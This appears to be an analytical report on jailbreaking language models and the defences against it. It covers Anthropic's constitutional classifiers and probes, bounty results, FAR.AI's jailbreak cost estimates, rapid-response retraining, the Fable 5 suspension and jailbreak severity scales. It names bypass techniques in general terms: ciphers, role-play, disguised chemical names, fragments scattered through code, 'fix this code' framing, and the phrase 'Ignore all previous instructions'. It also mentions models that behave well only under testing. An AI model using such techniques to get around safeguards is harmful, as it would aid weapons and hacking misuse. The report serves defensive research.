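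Only two of the 12 tests, those of RPO and Circuit Breakers, were about jailbreaks. The others were about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user. The two problems are related, but a prompt injection can look like an ordinary office request, which makes it harder to filter than a question about explosives.

The attackers also had almost unlimited computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of processors. By that standard, the spam filters that Lowd and Meek evaded were insecure too, yet filtering has kept most spam out of people's inboxes. The result shows that these defences can be broken, but not how much work it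 takes to discover a successful attack.

### The first comparisons with computer security

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, by David Williams-King and three colleagues, compares jailbreaks with older security problems, including memory errors, which decades of defensive research failed to stop in C and C++. Attackers could make a program treat data as code, and language models don't firmly separate data from instructions either. Williams-King and colleagues report that a widely known jailbreak, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", could override the system prompt of OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

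The paper compares the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-days. Professional software contains roughly 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, and an attacker may need only one. In 2024 bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while an effective defence required research. The paper's third case is the system networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. Its designers included no way to check whether a network's announcements were true, and engineers have struggled to add one since. Refusal training is likewise added late, after a model has learned most of what it can do.

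The other cases concern different dangers, such as a model that behaves well only during testing, as some malware does inside a virtual machine. For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the paper cites NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its bug rate to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in all.

Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, ideally ones with mathematical guarantees. The prediction assumes that jailbreaks will continue to take far fewer resources than defences. That was a fair description of 2024, but the balance could change, and the paper itself advises defenders to shift it by investing heavily in new techniques.

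In a 2024 talk, Carlini warned people working on AI safety that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on fooling image classifiers in ten years and made little progress. He demonstrated this on a defence published at a leading security conference. Its classifier labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. The inventors' own attack oddly made it more accurate, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

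He expected defences for language models to be harder to evaluate. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he thought nobody could do that for a language model, because nobody can write a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb". When a listener asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he agreed that it might, since a prompt has far fewer possible variations than a picture. He also thought his field might have made its problem too hard by giving the attacker full access to the model, which attackers of a hosted model don't have.

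*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreak defences are harder to evaluate than defences for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a limit on how far each pixel may change, whereas a jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, but a defence that blocks whatever the judge would call harmful gets a perfect score, even if the judge is often wrong. Companies also patch their hosted models without announcing it. This protects users, but a researcher who repeats an old attack and fails can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one attack.

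### Refusal training or every safeguard

Competing objectives affect only refusal training, because a separate classifier isn't trained to be helpful and an attacker can't set that goal against safety. Mismatched generalization also affects any classifier that is less capable than the model it guards, which is the weakness Goldwasser and her colleagues saw in small filters. The filters of 2023 were weak in practice. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts by only 9 percentage points, and two others lowered it by 3 and 2. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model, which is demanding but possible.

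The argument about late additions also applies mainly to training. For internet traffic, Williams-King and colleagues say the alternative to an expensive redesign was to build a secure layer on top of the insecure one. Classifiers and monitoring around a model are such layers.

Nasr and colleagues' results also apply to filters, with some reservations. Their automated attack had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a provider can keep secret, and three of the four filters were small models. But the human participants also got past the filters, and stricter settings would have blocked more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They did not test the effect of closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

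Rando and colleagues' concern applies to every safeguard, because each extra layer makes the system harder for outsiders to test. They argue that developers have improved the average case but barely changed the worst case, in which a determined attacker keeps trying until something works. They also discuss the opposing view that several imperfect layers may be enough, and accept that such systems have protected users and that newer models are generally harder to attack.

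## Classifier safeguards and the price of a universal jailbreak, 2025 to 2026

Wei and colleagues had called for safeguards about as sophisticated as the model they protect. In January 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that met this standard, because they were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They reasoned that an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that works for only one question leaves that person stuck at the next step.

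### How the classifiers work

Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, it allows explanations of household chemicals but not instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers in every category. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques, and added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would learn not to block such requests. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new training data. This makes it easier to retrain the classifiers often, as is necessary with spam filters.

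Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to check it before it is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so an attacker could evade it by asking the model to answer in a private code. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

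### The bounty and the public demo

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that together these participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

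None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. In many of the better reports, participants took advantage of the grading by asking a more innocent version of the question, or by obtaining answers so long that they happened to include enough of the points the grader checked for.

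Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because participants had often changed the questions so much that even a model with no safety training no longer gave the forbidden answer.

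The best participant obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation simplifies an illustrative model by Sharma and colleagues. It treats the steps as independent, which makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

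The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most for attackers who already have some training and lack only one or two answers. More than 30 reports contained at least half the detail on the easiest question, and four did on the hardest.

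The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a cheaper version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more examples of harmless content. The new version reduced the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test on chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. This was an increase of 19 refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to rule out chance. The false positive rate was about 1.74% with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

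From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded model in a public demo. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal. It paid the four $55,000 in total. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

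The demo was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. Participants learned from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have retrained them after investigating users who kept triggering them.

### The 2026 version

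Attackers then exploited the gap between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Other prompts had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

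Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it and sent on only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because it did not refuse anything itself.

In the final version the first stage is not a separate language model at all. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

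z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant b come from training, and a high z means that the exchange is probably harmful. One odd word can produce a high score, so the probe averages z over neighbouring tokens, 16 at a time during training. Training also counts the highest-scoring positions most heavily. Otherwise the probe would learn to give high scores to ordinary opening sentences just because some harmful exchanges start with them.

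The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, for which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe also helps with the weakness that Goldwasser and her colleagues saw in small filters. Timm and colleagues think probes can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text, because they use the model's internal representation of its answer. Probes and separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. But the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests.

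About 5.5% of traffic goes on from the probe to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version with eight forbidden questions, and counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained at least half the normal detail on more than five:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Live traffic refused |
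|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 methods used against the earlier pair got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported an average of 27 hours to find one. One method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers from either of the last two systems, although outside experts broke the third system with considerable effort and automated tools. Participants attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

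It is much clearer that the final version uses less compute than that it is more robust. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and a twenty-ninth as much as the earlier pair. But at the rate high-risk vulnerabilities were found in the earlier pair, 198,000 queries would have revealed about four, and when about four are expected, one or none will be found by chance more than one time in ten.

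A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in every million. If 100 of the million were malicious, as in the example at the start of this report, at most a fifth of the blocks would be correct. That is far better than the 1% in the example, and the 400 or more wrongly blocked requests are few enough for a commercial service to tolerate.

### How long experts need

Anthropic was testing its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has examined more than 30 leading models from various companies since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts have found weaknesses in every system they tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, they needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

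In *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies (2025) reports that the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a large increase but still about one working day. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, so developers have evidently protected most heavily against the misuse they fear most. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models, because differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

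The Institute's later tests gave similar times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

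For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI used a design much like Anthropic's. Classifiers that read the model's activations can pause an answer while a second check decides whether it is harmful. A slower model, called a safety reasoner, examines any conversation that a quick first screen links to biology or hacking. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on deliberately difficult cases this monitoring caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking material. Hacking is harder to screen because people who defend computer systems, whom OpenAI wants to help, ask many of the same questions as attackers.

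The Institute tested Sol's safeguards in several rounds before launch, and after each round OpenAI tried to fix the problems the Institute reported. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits for them. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the Institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

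OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to running one A100 graphics chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI fixed the weakness. Like the ChatGPT update of November 2023, the fix stopped a known attack, which is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones.

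The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, which is a bad sign for defenders. Earlier attacks often made answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that split up the question and disguised the answer, and found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of ability disappears as models become more capable. The Institute's jailbreaks also appeared to leave Sol's hacking ability intact.

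OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them hard to find. It expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would have to do far more work, and monitoring would have many chances to detect the attack. A universal jailbreak would spare the attacker most of that work, so OpenAI prioritizes defending against universal jailbreaks over those that unlock a single task.

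### FAR.AI's price list

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to express discovery cost in dollars, using the same attacks on every model. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request on their own, for example by asking the model to complete a missing part of a fictional technical manual. The rest were additions: 21 supporting devices such as an invented persona or a claim of authority, 17 ways of encoding or converting the text, and 6 follow-up messages.

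The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced jailbreaker put together. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were openly malicious. The other half asked for technical details with hardly any innocent use, so that an attacker could not simply remove the suspicious words.

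Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive. Each combination therefore began with eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it went on to 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it faced all 72. A combination that then reached the 75% threshold counted as universal for that domain. These are the results from July 2026, counting a combination once even if it was universal in several domains:

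| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The jailbreaker's experience mattered a lot on the weaker models. On Grok, 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since the expert's combinations also worked on the model and domain pairs where random ones had worked.

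Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology even on the weaker models, Grok and Gemini. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was generally about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. Like Davies's times, these results suggest that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on where its developer has put the effort.

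The average cost in the table is the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak and be confident that it works reliably. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on 103 in total. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a small risk of error. The expected cost is roughly

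price per attempt × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/u) × r

Here s is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, u is the share that also pass the full test, and r is a correction for successes that are minor variations on one idea. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, 1% pass the full test, and all the successes are distinct, so that r = 1. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs about 88 cents, and goes through about 100 combinations, for a total of about $88. If r were 2, the total would double. Timm and colleagues obtained these figures:

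| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok's cyber domain. The two figures differ apparently because the announcement uses the simple average. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a lot but the models' ranking did not.

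The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit, not a price anyone paid. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. An attacker should then expect to test more than 300 before finding one that works, if any does. The limit applies to an attacker who picks combinations at random using FAR.AI's tools, which an ordinary criminal doesn't have.

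The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgements of 600 answers, and the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks while wrongly counting 2.3% of the failures as successes. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some may have been of little use to an attacker.

Timm and colleagues attribute the jailbreak resistance of the two best-defended models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. In the announcement, Timm and colleagues argue that other developers could close the gap with public methods, and that until they do, an attacker refused by one model can try another with weaker safeguards.

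### Why the Institute succeeded where FAR.AI found nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the Institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. The most obvious reason is that FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 combinations in advance and sent the same follow-up messages whatever the model answered. The Institute's experts could study each refusal and change the attack, as Nasr and colleagues had done to break defences that stopped older attacks.

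Timm and colleagues expect fixed attacks to stop making progress against the strongest models. The live-search methods they left out can be particularly effective against these models. Those methods include an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in February 2026.

Unlike ordinary attackers, the Institute could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Such feedback helps attackers, as Lowd and Meek found with spam filters. A normal user sees only that the system refused, not which layer blocked the request or how close it came to succeeding. OpenAI may also suspend users whose requests are repeatedly flagged.

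The tests also differed in timing and kind of task. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses that the Institute reported before launch. FAR.AI sent its requests as ordinary chat messages, whereas the Institute's jailbreaks covered long hacking tasks in which the model uses tools. Longer tasks give monitors more to examine, but they also let an attacker split the work into steps that each look harmless.

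FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 therefore can't be read as the price of hiring an expert. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800, about an eighth of that limit. The $1,800 leaves out the years the experts spent training, and an attacker without the Institute's access might need much longer than six hours.

Neither test shows how long an adaptive expert with an ordinary account would take. Cunningham and colleagues' bounty comes closer, because its participants could change their attacks as they went. None found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours. But they were attacking Claude Sonnet 4.5 with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not asking Sol for help with hacking.

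## How developers report, rate and fix jailbreaks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so both need to learn about new jailbreaks and fix them before many people use them. Over decades, software makers developed a routine for handling security flaws with reporting channels, severity scores and patches. Language-model developers are now adapting that routine to jailbreaks.

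### Retraining a filter on a few examples

Most research on jailbreak defences had looked for a model or filter that no attack could defeat. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed and learning from them quickly. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing its logs.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes similar ones for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and had the model make 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
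3. The developer retrains the input classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests.

They tried this on six kinds of attack against three models, and altered each kind to see whether the classifier had learned more than its training examples. For attacks that encode the request, the classifier trained on a cipher that shifts each letter of the alphabet and on numeric codes for letters, and was then tested on Morse code.

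Retraining after one example of each kind of attack reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. If 500 of 1,000 attacks in each group had worked before, about 2 of the familiar ones and 32 of the altered ones would still work. Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that needs less computation, in which a language model writes text patterns to search for. It reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but worked much less well against altered ones, as antivirus signatures did against repacked malware.

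The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and altered ones. When it trained on the full set of variants, about 1.3% succeeded.

The gain did not come from blocking everything that looked unusual. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, and refusals of harmless requests from real ChatGPT users rose only slightly. But the training data included harmless requests from the same collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that collection.

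Peng and colleagues also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would test the retrained classifier and keep changing the attack. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the retraining works may be able to design attacks that defeat it.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing successful jailbreaks and on each one doing limited harm. If a single answer could cause a disaster, retraining afterwards would come too late. The method is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, or to attackers who try a new jailbreak on mild requests before using it for dangerous ones.

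### Time to bypass and time to respond

AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, an announcement of a contest in which teams attack and defend chatbots, traces this approach to the people who fought spam at Google, Facebook and other companies. It quotes Pedram Keyani, a founding member of Facebook's site integrity team who now works at OpenAI. His team judged itself by how fast it detected new types of attack, responded to them and limited the damage.

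AI Village recommends tracking two measures. *Time to bypass* is how long attackers are expected to need to find a reliable way past the defence. *Time to respond* is how long the defender then takes to notice and block it. Time to bypass is close to the discovery cost, measured in days instead of money, and time to respond largely determines the lifetime of a break. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) uses an older model of computer security that divides the response into the time to detect a successful attack and the time to restore a safe state.

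Suppose attackers need B days on average to find a bypass, the developer needs R days to close it, and the attackers then start again. The share of the time during which a bypass is open is

R / (B + R).

If the time to bypass (B) is 20 days and the response time (R) is 5 days, a bypass is open 20% of the time. Halving R to 2.5 days or doubling B to 40 days reduces this to about 11%. In this model, a developer that can't make its classifier harder to break can get the same benefit by repairing it faster.

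The model assumes that the developer eventually notices every bypass. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly, R may be months, and faster retraining won't help. AI Village calls detection remarkably difficult and reports that mature teams spend far more on detection than on developing their models. Once a team notices an attack, it can start with a crude fix such as a blocklist and retrain the classifier later.

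AI Village considers jailbreaks inevitable for any model. It would judge Anthropic by how quickly the company fixes them, including those nobody reports to it, and by how well the fixes work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

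On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers had presented a security exercise as a repair job, reportedly with the prompt "fix this code". At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

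One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

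On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after going offline.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because it gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

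A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". In this account, the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. Both this account and Anthropic's story of the 90-minute deadline come from unnamed people. They could both be true, since officials may have argued with the company for hours without telling it exactly what worried them.

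Anthropic looked at what this bypass had produced, while the government seems to have been more concerned about what the underlying model could do. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. From that point of view, a minor bypass is worrying because a worse one might follow.

The evidence favours Anthropic on this bypass, although the company itself ran the comparison with weaker models. The evidence on the wider risk is less clear. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in July using a fixed set of attacks. But in June, three weeks without a discovery would have been too short a time to show that the safeguards could withstand skilled attackers for long.

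### The fix and the safety margin

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

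The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic did not give a rate for altered versions of that technique. Handling altered versions was the harder of the two tests that Peng and colleagues ran.

The fix, a new classifier, also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, though Anthropic did not say by how much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it was first released.

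These complaints are partly a result of the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. In July Anthropic described four categories of request and how Fable 5's classifiers should treat them:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate |
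| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An ability is "dual use" when attackers and defenders both need it, so the classifier can't distinguish their requests without information about who is asking and who gave permission.

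Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk category, since other models could find the same flaws. The exploit demonstration fits less well. It added little to what attackers could already do, but Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so this looks like output the classifiers should have stopped. Anthropic nevertheless described the whole episode as routine defensive work.

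The new classifier may not hinder attackers much. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the user could get much the same help. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without making the public much safer.

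### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for deciding whether Amazon's finding justified a shutdown. Software makers have had a scale for rating security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), since 2005. Anthropic had published a draft scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

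The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
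- *Breadth* is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Capability gain depends on knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak may therefore produce work that impresses a security expert but take a patient jailbreaker to operate, or it may be easy to use but produce nothing of value.

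The sum of the scores gives a minimum level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if Anthropic can't fix the weakness soon. But if the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of Java programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers by sending them a short piece of text. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would have a gain of 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

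A moving baseline helps a developer decide what to fix first. But a jailbreak's rating can then fall because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though that release leaves attackers better off. The scale measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, and a government may also want to know the total danger.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, uses a formula without such a baseline. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

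10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × Q).

V is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak works on, M the share of models, S the share of harmful subjects, and Q the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 companies' models, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for what attackers could do without the jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models scores higher because more systems need repair, but under Anthropic's draft its rating can be lower because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

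In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released version 1.0 of its own scale. It also covers only hacking jailbreaks, and its four factors closely match Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how the Forum scores each one from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
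| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
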